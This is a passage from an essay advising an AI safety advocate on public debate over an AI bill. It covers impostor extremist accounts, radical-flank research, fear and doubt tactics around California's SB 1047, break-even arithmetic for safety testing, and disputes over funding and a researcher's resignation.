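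Lehane's position has a reasonable argument behind it. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill his children may conclude that attacking its chief executive is self-defence. This can happen without advocates intending it, because a warning that reaches millions will reach a few people who are unstable. Some advocates have also gone beyond warnings, as Sherman did when he said that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risk.

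Safety advocates can answer that calling a product dangerous is different from telling people to attack its maker. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than speaking. Leaders of AI companies have given the same warning, including Altman, who in 2023 signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the warning alone were incitement, he would be partly to blame for the attack on his own home.

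A defender of Lehane could reply that he objected to incendiary language, not to the warning itself. The distinction is fair, but Lehane would then have to say which language he meant. To show that it contributed to this attack, he would also need evidence of what the attacker had read or heard and why it mattered. Without that evidence, the most anyone can say is that violent talk may make violence more likely, which is reason enough to avoid it.

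Build American AI deserves the same standard of proof. John Doomer posted the rifle two weeks before the attack, but that doesn't show that the attacker saw it. Lorenz and Johnston make the better point that people associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of language for the attacks. If they were right to do so, John Doomer's posts were dangerous even as a joke, because an unstable reader might have taken them seriously. If such language is harmless, they had no grounds for blaming safety advocates. This contradiction may not apply to Lehane, who says he takes no part in running the super PAC.

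### Whether extremists harm moderates

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest. Participants learned about a protest, and the researchers randomly varied how extreme it was. In the extreme versions, activists blocked a highway or vandalised property, for example. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

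In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protesters behaved more extremely. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. This happened largely regardless of their politics or earlier views on the issue. The researchers traced the effect to participants thinking the extreme actions immoral and feeling less connected to the people who took them.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found what looks like the opposite in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme methods or aims than the rest. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, people read the same description of a moderate group alongside varying descriptions of another group from the same movement. When the other group used radical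 tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

The results are compatible because they concern different groups. Feinberg and colleagues measured support for a movement whose protesters had gone too far, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for a separate group whose members had not.

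A fake extremist should therefore hurt safety advocates when readers think he is typical of them, and may help them when readers see him as part of a separate fringe. On X, readers are more likely to think he is typical. Simpson and colleagues described the moderates to every participant, but someone who comes across the picture of John Doomer's rifle sees no moderates alongside it. An opponent who shares the picture with the comment "this is what they want" makes that mistake even more likely.

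The extremist's effect on public support depends on how many readers think he is typical. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that readers who think he is typical lower their support for an AI bill by four points out of 100, while readers who put him in a separate fringe raise theirs by two. Average support then falls if more than a third of readers think he is typical. If 60% do, it falls by 1.6 points. If a clear condemnation from safety advocates halves that share to 30%, average support instead rises by 0.2 points. The benefit comes from changing the minds of people who have already seen the post. Showing it to everyone else in order to condemn it would gain almost nothing.

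These conclusions go beyond what the experiments tested. The experiments dealt with protests by groups, not threats from one anonymous account, and they measured opinions shortly after people had read about the protests. None of the protesters turned out to be an impostor. Once readers learn that a contractor for an industry group ran the account, they may turn against that group, or they may forget the correction and still remember the rifle.

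People who study or advise the AI safety movement are also divided about radical flanks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, told Transformer that a flank can draw attention that helps everyone, but that violence can make a whole movement feel "tarnished". Her example of the benefit is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the blockades, but her organisation credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then gained ground. The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". The experiments suggest he is right if the public can't tell the two groups apart. Insulate Britain is a poor comparison for John Doomer, because its activists were real and wanted something that moderates could also campaign for.

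### What to do about a violent post

If the tester finds a violent post in her thread, she should save it before doing anything else, including reporting it, because the platform may remove it. Her record should include a screenshot showing the date, the post's address, a copy on an archiving site, and a list of accounts that shared it. On X, she should also note the poster's numeric account identifier if she can find it, since an owner can change the handle but not the number.

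Anyone who sees a post threatening a particular person or place should contact the police and warn the target immediately, even if they suspect the post is fake, because they may be wrong. They should report other violent posts to the platform and to any group the account claims to belong to, which can check whether it knows the person behind the account.

She should not repost it, even to say how disgusting it is. If she needs to tell someone what it contained, she can describe it in a sentence, or send her screenshot privately to a reporter or the legislator's office.

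Next she can check how old the account is, whether it ever posts about anything except violence and AI, whether anyone she trusts has met its owner, and who shares its posts. These checks don't prove much, because real people also open anonymous accounts and post about one subject, and opponents are happy to share a real extremist's posts. Suppose one violent account in twenty is fake, and opponents share the posts of 80% of the fake ones and 40% of the real ones. Learning that opponents shared an account's posts would then raise the chance that it is fake from 5% to about 10%. In the John Doomer case, the organisation's admission settled the question, which reading the posts could not have done.

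If hardly anyone has seen the post, she can stop there. If people are already discussing it, she should condemn it once, in words that would be right whoever wrote it: "Threatening people who work on AI is wrong. I don't know who runs this account, and I'd say the same whoever it was." She shouldn't add that people are understandably frightened. That may be true, but readers will take it as an excuse for the threat.

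If a reporter asks again the next day, she can send the same statement with its original date. Writing a new one for every ugly post by a stranger would suggest that she is responsible for what strangers post. It would also let whoever runs the account control how she spends her time.

### Calling everyone a plant

Advocates usually can't know whether an embarrassing supporter works for the other side, though some do. After a case like John Doomer's, they will be tempted to make that accusation every time. If Stop AI had said it was set up when OpenAI locked down its offices, and the threat had then turned out to come from one of the group's own members, its condemnation would have looked worthless. Sherman made his remark about data centres on his own podcast, which shows that embarrassing statements can come from real advocates.

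Condemning the violence is right whether the account is real or fake. Calling the account a plant would be wrong if it is real, and won't be persuasive without proof. A false accusation can also be dangerous, because someone who knows the writer and could have talked to him or to the police may decide there is nobody to worry about.

Opponents of the safety movement make the same mistake. Obsolete reports that when Coxon's resignation message spread widely, some of them attributed its reach to a conspiracy. Anyone who asks opponents for evidence that a whistleblower is a plant should also have evidence before calling an extremist one.

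When the evidence is good, exposing an impersonator can hurt the sponsor more than the posts hurt the target. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, lists the John Doomer account among its reasons and says that more than fifty grassroots organisations have joined. But it also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, although the people it names are OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, a data company. This gives the other side something to deny, when the campaign could have relied on an admitted fact. It would have lost nothing by naming the two men instead of the companies. Advocates should be just as careful with larger cases. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes one, but it doesn't show that any particular rude stranger is fake.

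### Answering mockery with mockery

The tester might be tempted to answer "Doomers are dumb" with a cartoon of her opponents as drooling idiots. Her friends would enjoy it, but anyone undecided would see two groups insulting each other, and only her insult would be signed. If she then complained about the pictures of people with Down syndrome, somebody would post her cartoon underneath.

The Tech Oversight Project suggested a better use for those pictures, which is to ask candidates why they were comfortable taking endorsements from a group that mocked their colleagues this way. The question insults nobody, and candidates have to face voters, while an anonymous account can ignore criticism. A candidate might fairly answer that an outside vendor made the memes, but would then have to say whether the group should have hired that vendor.

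Most mockery is too minor for any of this, and she can ignore it. She can also joke about an opponent's claim without insulting him. If someone says that people like her would have been afraid of calculators, she can reply that she likes her calculator, and that somebody tested it before it went on sale.

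## Answering fear, uncertainty and doubt

The commenter politely said it was wiser to wait because nobody knows what the bill would do to hospitals or small firms. He may have been right that nobody knows, and the tester can't refute that. She can show how much the uncertainty matters for the vote, but first she has to work out whether he is warning her about the bill or saying there is too little evidence to act.

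### Fear of the alternative and doubt about the evidence

The engineer Gene Amdahl left IBM in 1970 to build competing computers. He complained that IBM's sales staff instilled "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in customers who were considering his machines. The sales staff didn't have to prove that Amdahl's computers were worse, because a manager would be blamed if a newcomer's machine broke but probably not if IBM's did.

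Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, quotes Amdahl's complaint and adds a later case. In 1996 the owners of DR-DOS, a rival to Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system, accused Microsoft of using FUD against it and of announcing products that did not yet exist so that customers would wait for them. In internal memos, Bill Gates and other executives admitted that DR-DOS was better, and Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million. In other memos, leaked around Halloween 1998 and known as the Halloween documents, Microsoft employees concluded that FUD would not work against free software such as Linux, because so many people held copies of the code that customers had no reason to fear it would vanish.

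According to The Conversation, the heads of four tobacco companies met a public relations adviser at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer. The next month the industry published a statement in 448 publications that questioned the research and promised more. In 1969 the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts people already had in mind.

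IBM's sales staff frightened people away from an alternative, while the tobacco companies told people that nobody knew enough to justify a change. Writers often call both strategies FUD because both discourage change, but they need different answers. A frightening claim is usually about something specific that people can check, such as how a bill would affect a programmer. Doubt may contain no false statement. In 1976 the head of research at British American Tobacco, Brown and Williamson's parent company, conceded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

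Safety advocates can use both strategies too. They are spreading fear if they say that a company's next model might kill everybody but give neither a reason nor a probability, and using doubt if they say that nobody has proved the model safe but would accept no proof.

### The claim that SB 1047 would jail developers

California's SB 1047 shows how a real clause in a bill can lead to a frightening claim. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024).

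That summer the startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported.

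At that stage the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms a model might reasonably cause and how likely their safety plan was to fail. But perjury in California requires wilfully stating something you know to be false. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that honest mistakes and wrong predictions were not perjury. The letter's claim was false because a developer who failed to foresee a misuse would have committed no crime.

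Other opponents made better arguments. The notes to an Andreessen Horowitz podcast said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could mean jail. This was nearly right, but it left out that the developer would have to know the statement was false. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. It objected that company officers would have to swear to vague judgements about risk, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. Their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable harm, making the certificates less informative. This is a reasonable worry about a badly drafted duty, and Wiener's answer to Y Combinator doesn't resolve it.

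Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* describes a hypothetical case in which police investigate a model's developer for perjury after an attacker uses the model to write a deceptive email. It compares this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. But the bill's perjury clause concerned the developer's own sworn statements, not a customer's actions. A closer comparison would be prosecuting a Ford executive who swore that the brakes had passed a test when he knew they had failed.

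Legislators amended the bill in August. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) describes the main changes.

| Provision | Before the amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in safety documents | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks |
| When the attorney general could sue | For negligent safety practices, before any harm | Only once serious harm had happened or was imminent |
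| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A smaller board of experts |

Brookings thinks that misreadings of the bill contributed to some of these changes. Critics had said, for example, that developers would have to guarantee safety, although the text stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. But Anthropic asked for the limit on when the attorney general could sue, which Brookings considers the most significant amendment. Dropping the perjury provision may have made little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury.

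Some of the confusion came from the bill's wording. One passage limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, but another seemed to apply it to every covered model. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the requirement would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Brookings hesitates to call her claim a misrepresentation, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded, and the wording became clear only with the final amendments.

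Wiener also seems to have made a mistake. His July letter said that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but according to Brookings, the bill at the time also allowed suits over negligence before any harm occurred. A sponsor who accuses others of inaccuracy should check his own summary against the bill's text, because opponents will look for errors in it.

Disputed claims also gained authority as people repeated them. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, says that Li and several members of Congress made false claims about the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, cited them when she opposed it, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter. Someone who read only that letter would have seen a list of respected people but no reference to a clause in the bill that they could check.

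Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, not by how risky their uses were. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The perjury clause had already been removed, so the jail claim may have helped change the bill, but nobody has shown that it caused the veto.

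In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) advised supporters to tailor their later efforts to what had happened. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Brookings says much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Even so, the California State Senate (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, counts Wiener among the authors of the country's three strongest state laws on the most advanced AI. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so it cannot show whether SB 1047 would have driven them out of California, as opponents predicted.

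If someone says the tester's bill would jail programmers, she should quote the clause he means and say what it punishes. She can then ask, "If you think an honest mistake could fall under this, which words would you change?" Someone who shares Andreessen Horowitz's worry can answer that, and the answer may improve the bill.

### The charge that warnings of catastrophe are FUD

Critics say that AI companies' own warnings are a form of FUD. Kherroubi Garcia, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, thinks the strategy has evolved from IBM making people nervous about Amdahl's products to AI companies making people nervous about their own. He cites OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 and Anthropic's April 2026 decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In his view, the companies want to persuade the public that only they can be trusted with such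 dangerous products.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI with tobacco. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about harms that have not happened yet. In 2023, when European politicians were negotiating rules on documented problems such as discrimination, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that talking about future harms worked than planned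 it together.

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused some large companies of stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar argument about "baptists and bootleggers", an American expression for moralists and profiteers who support the same restriction. In its version, idealists want AI rules to protect the public, and established companies want them because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

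If Ng's accusation is right, we would expect large AI companies to welcome strict laws, whereas if Kayser-Bril's is right, they would issue warnings and then resist any enforceable law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic had it weakened, which counts against Ng's accusation and fits Kayser-Bril's fairly well. But this is only one bill, and OpenAI has since backed bills that would require independent audits.

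Some of the people giving the warnings also behaved differently from the companies. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most celebrated AI researchers, endorsed SB 1047. The Nation (2024) noted their support in an article arguing that opponents had exaggerated the bill's dangers. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which is evidence against the claim that he was acting on behalf of a large technology company.

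Companies didn't invent the worry either. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces it to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before Silicon Valley tycoons did. This history counters the claim that the idea began as marketing, though companies can still use it that way. Kherroubi Garcia blurs the distinction by including the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause among his examples of Big Tech's FUD, even though the institute is a nonprofit with no AI model to sell.

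Kayser-Bril's evidence about the moratorium is weaker than it looks. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors without making them stop, so an executive could sincerely want a general pause and still continue his company's work. Kayser-Bril's European example shows only that one event followed another.

A warning can be true even if it is also good advertising. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 now looks excessive, because the company released the full model nine months later and no disaster followed. Anthropic was concerned that people would use Mythos for cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the idea that AI could carry out a serious attack is no longer speculative. The break-in doesn't show why Anthropic gave its warning, but the warning could be right whatever the reason.

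The tester doesn't have to vouch for any company's sincerity, because distrust of the companies is a reason for outside testing. If an executive warns of catastrophe, the tester can ask him which binding rule he supports that would cost his company money.

### Doubt as a political tool

Doubt is harder to assess because much about AI is uncertain. In *October Newsletter* (2018), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced a paper on whether scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which aims at something else, such as avoiding regulation. The same remark can be either kind, and a speaker can have both aims.

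At the time he found little that was clearly politicised. Sceptics were not paying for advertisements, and most of them argued courteously. But he thought such a campaign would work unusually well. The people building the technology also know the most about it, as if tobacco growers had been the leading experts on cancer. Many computer scientists were already honest sceptics, partly because earlier hype about AI had ended in lost funding, so a campaign could quote people it had never paid. The uncertainty would last, because nobody can run a trial on a machine that doesn't exist. Some of the companies involved also ran search engines and social networks, which could help a campaign reach the public.

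Baum did not say that the sceptics were wrong. He also foresaw that companies might profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and escape regulation, and Kayser-Bril made roughly that accusation eight years later. Since Baum wrote, large sums have gone into politics through groups such as Leading the Future, but money spent opposing a regulation doesn't necessarily go towards spreading doubt about the danger.

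He advised honest sceptics to be careful about speaking where others would use their remarks politically. That may be too much to ask, since nearly every event on AI policy now has a political purpose. A sceptic could still speak, but explain which conclusions her doubts don't support. For example, an engineer who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away can add that she would still like outsiders to test this year's models.

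Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares the AI industry's conflict of interest with that of tobacco and oil companies, and wants people to call out "AI risk denial" as they would climate denial. But the consensus he appeals to is largely that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they already think the risk is serious. Unlike the tobacco companies, which disputed established facts, someone who doubts an AI catastrophe is usually disputing a forecast. Yampolskiy himself accepts that "scepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can test the systems yet.

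### The study of 27 patterns in 100 news articles

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways this can happen, including lobbying, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws, hyping the technology and playing down its risks. Researchers at several universities drew up the list over ten months of weekly meetings.

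They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had gathered. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They chose 181 Reuters stories with relevant headlines and took a sample of these. Two team members read each article separately, marked the patterns they saw and settled their differences by discussion.

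The team counted 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all by Reuters, contained none. The most common argument in support of the industry was that regulation stifles innovation, found in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, found in 15.

These counts depend heavily on judgement. Before the discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no pattern in common. The counts also depend on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3% of the Reuters sample, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. So people who learn about AI companies from stories shared by like-minded colleagues will probably form a different impression from people who read news agency reports.

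Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture takes place or whether it changed any law. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, repeated in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) that they could not draw a causal connection, but added that attempts at capture seem to "hint" at citizens losing influence. The article's headline omits these caveats.

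The study is a useful list of things to look for, but it can't show whether a particular argument is wrong. Some regulations do stifle innovation. If the owner of a small firm says the bill would raise his costs, and the tester replies that researchers have identified this as a narrative of corporate capture, she hasn't addressed whether they would rise.

### Snowdon's objection to the tobacco comparison

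Snowdon (2025), in *The Corporate Playbook*, argues that comparing an industry's tactics with those of tobacco companies is mostly a way to discredit that industry. He writes about food, alcohol and gambling, but his argument applies to AI too. He cites a list of 35 papers on the political activity of "unhealthy" industries and says that none compared those industries with a harmless one. So the papers can't show that only harmful industries use these tactics.

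Snowdon finds the same tactics among campaigners. The charity Action on Smoking and Health published accounts of its successful campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban. He checks these accounts against a standard list of six tobacco-industry strategies and finds five of them, including lobbying, commissioning research and splitting the opposition. He still faults the tobacco companies, but for suppressing evidence and hiding what they knew about the dangers of cigarettes, not for holding events or filing lawsuits.

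The Institute of Economic Affairs, which published his paper, does not disclose its donors, but British American Tobacco has acknowledged funding the institute. This is a good reason to check his claims, but his argument still needs an answer. His main point applies to Birhane and colleagues, who had no comparison group either. If they had studied articles about safety advocates, they would have found lobbying, private meetings and sponsored research as well.

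*How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) shows that the comparison with tobacco can be useful but is sometimes applied too broadly. It reports that whistleblowers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, accused managers of shutting down research that pointed to harm to children. If the accusation is true, this is the kind of concealment that Snowdon condemns. But Jones and Sunderland also count congressional fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy as tech industry influence, because most of Open Philanthropy's money came from a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy also funds AI safety work, so the comparison covers some of the people who want stricter rules.

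The tester should therefore mention tobacco only if she can say who hid what, and when. The comparison fits the risk of extinction badly, since several heads of AI companies have warned about that risk in public. It would fit much better if a company found a dangerous fault in a model, kept it secret and told legislators there was no evidence of a problem.

### Known, disputed and unknown

The commenter who wants to wait may have no connection with any industry, and the tester can answer him without deciding whether he does. She can begin by separating what is known from what is disputed or unknown. She can point to the bill's text, which applies to companies that build the most powerful models, so a hospital would have no tests to run. People disagree about whether developers would pass on the cost of testing or release their models later, and she can look for estimates. Nobody knows whether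 a model released next year would cause a disaster without the bill, and she should say so herself, even if admitting uncertainty affects how much people trust her.

Then she should point out that the committee is deciding whether to pass the bill now, pass a weaker one or wait, not whether AI is dangerous. Waiting has its own risks, so she can ask him what he would wait for and when he expects to have it. If he says "until the safety institute publishes its trial in March", she can weigh that proposal. If he would wait until there is no uncertainty left, he is against the bill and ought to give his reasons.

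### Calculating the break-even point

Suppose that outside testing costs $2 million a year and is meant to prevent a cyberattack costing $500 million, the damage figure in SB 1047. Since $2 million is 0.4% of $500 million, the rule pays for itself if it reduces the chance of such an attack in any year by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The value of the rule depends on how much testing reduces the chance of an attack, not on the chance itself. If the chance is 1% a year and testing would prevent half of such attacks, the reduction is 0.5 percentage points and the rule is worth having, but if testing would prevent only a quarter, the reduction is 0.25 points and the rule costs more than it saves. The reduction needed rises with the cost of testing. If an opponent shows that testing would cost $20 million, the rule has to reduce the chance by four points, which is impossible if the chance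 was only 1%.

This gives them something definite to argue about. He can say that the tests would cost more or catch less than she thinks, and either claim might change her mind.

The calculation also shows why doubt alone is not a reason to wait. Suppose there is an even chance that testing reduces the risk by one point and an even chance that it does nothing. The average reduction is half a point, which is still above the 0.4-point threshold, so the rule is worth $2.5 million a year on average and costs $2 million. A person who says "we don't know that it works, so we shouldn't do it" is treating an uncertain benefit as if it were zero. A safety advocate who counts the full point is making the opposite mistake. Doubt justifies rejecting the rule only if it brings the average below the threshold. If the chance that testing works is only one in three, for example, the average falls to about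 0.33 points, and the rule costs more than it is worth.

Waiting does make sense in some cases. Suppose a study will show in a year whether testing works. If the committee can repeal the rule at no cost, it should act now, because it gains $0.5 million on average in the meantime and can still use the study. But if setting up the tests costs $3 million that nobody can recover, acting now spends that money for certain, while waiting spends it only if the study is favourable. Waiting then saves $1.5 million on average and gives up only $0.5 million.

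The commenter's case for waiting is therefore strongest if the bill would be hard to reverse and good evidence is on its way, but weak if nobody is collecting that evidence. Outside testing would show how often models have dangerous faults, so rejecting it for lack of evidence could keep that evidence from being collected.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Anyone can abuse this calculation by assuming a large enough loss. If an advocate puts the loss at $500 trillion, a rule costing $2 million pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss by one in 250 million. Nobody can measure or sensibly estimate a change that small, so the same reasoning would justify almost any rule, including useless ones.

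This argument would also justify the opposite rule. An opponent could say that testing might delay a careful company and let a reckless one overtake it, raising the chance of catastrophe by one in 200 million. The bill would then look harmful, and the debate would depend on which side had made up the larger number. Yudkowsky called this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile even if there is only a minute chance he is telling the truth.

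Some warnings about extinction still deserve attention, since the median estimate in the 2016 survey of researchers was 5%. But an advocate can't justify the bill just by multiplying that 5% by the value of everything on Earth, because the bill would remove only part of the risk and might remove none. She has to explain how outside testers would find the fault, what the company would have to do about it, and why that would make a disaster less likely.

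An advocate for an AI bill can often make her case without mentioning extinction. If preventing a $500 million cyberattack is enough to justify the bill, a legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction can still vote for it. If the bill is worth passing only when she counts the risk of extinction, she should say so and give a range of estimates, not only the one that best supports her case.

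Her opponents have to meet the same standard. An investor who says that a three-week delay could lead to a million deaths, because AI might cure cancer, is also multiplying a guess by an enormous number. He should explain which cure the tests would delay and why a million people would die if it arrived three weeks later.

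## Answering attacks on motives and paid campaigns

The investor who says that delay leads to deaths probably owns shares that would lose value because of the delay. Someone in the tester's thread will point this out, and someone else will ask who funds the groups behind her bill. Within an hour people will be comparing donor lists, and nobody will have said whether three weeks of testing would delay a cure.

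Debates about AI risk easily turn into debates about money, because money is simpler to talk about. Judging whether outsiders could find a dangerous fault in a model takes technical knowledge, but anyone can understand that a man took $5,000 for a video. The charge of a financial motive usually has some truth in it, since anyone who works on AI policy full time has an employer or a donor, and it sometimes deserves an answer.

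### When it is fair to ask who pays

A speaker's financial interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Suppose two economists have studied whether outside testing is expensive, and neither shows her working. The independent economist would report a high cost in 80% of cases where the cost is high and in 20% of cases where it is low. The other works for an AI company and would report a high cost in 95% of cases where it is high and in 80% of cases where it is low. A listener who starts out thinking that a high cost is as likely as not should raise her estimate to 80% if the independent economist reports a high cost, but only to 54% if the company's economist does.

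The salary therefore makes the company economist's report nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't turn the report into evidence that testing is cheap. If she reported a low cost, against her employer's interest, her word would count for as much as the independent economist's. If she published her figures, the tester could check them, and who had paid for them would matter much less. It would still matter a little, because a company can commission five studies and publish only the one it likes.

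The question is also fair when the debate is about influence. The tester's bill would give outside experts a say over when a company can release its product, so her opponents may reasonably ask who funds those experts. She could propose that the bill bar the experts from owning shares in AI companies and require them to disclose their donors.

None of this settles whether a model is dangerous. For example, a donor list doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

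### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 all of this happened on a very large scale. On the 8th, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by 25 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the warning, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the past year.

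People who suspected a stunt asked what Coxon stood to gain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of receiving his shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, however. It is hard to say how alarm would affect that stake, because it might make OpenAI's technology look more valuable or bring rules that make it less valuable. Coxon had also just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He may have gained in non-financial ways, such as fame.

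The Daily Wire objected that Coxon had been an entry-level employee at Anthropic for at most five months, too short a time to become a whistleblower. The same article says he had spent about three years at OpenAI, and in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) he describes three years of research across the two companies. The objection somewhat weakens anything he says about Anthropic's private conduct. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what the race would make it do later. His most striking factual claim was about what the people building AI believe, and Hubinger confirmed it under his own name. Whether those people are right depends on arguments that others had made for years before Coxon resigned.

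### The critics' case

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer saw Coxon's thread as the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied by calling the affair a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" and said someone had laid the groundwork long before.

Thayer had three pieces of evidence. First, people known for warning about extinction had shared the post in its first minutes, when a platform's algorithm is deciding how widely to show it. Second, many of them belonged to networks funded by both Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Third, Thayer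 thought it suspicious that the resignation came so close to the release of what he considered the most radical AI bill ever introduced.

Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported more specifically that DEY., a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One unnamed source, who Pirate Wires says had direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

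Industry figures had been making the general charge for at least a year. In October 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that David Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately suggested that some safety groups were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups told Zeff that this was an attempt to intimidate them. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" combines the largely true claim that a few rich donors pay for much of the work on AI risk with the claim that their money, $1 billion by his account, produced the public's dislike of AI.

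Sacks has a reasonable point about independence. If one donor supports a research institute, a campaign group and a fellowship for reporters, a legislator who hears the same warning from all three may think she is hearing three independent opinions when they are closer to one. Donors also decide which questions researchers can afford to study. But donors tend to choose people who already agree with them. Yudkowsky, for example, was writing about the danger before Facebook existed. Shared funding therefore doesn't show that anyone changed a view for money.

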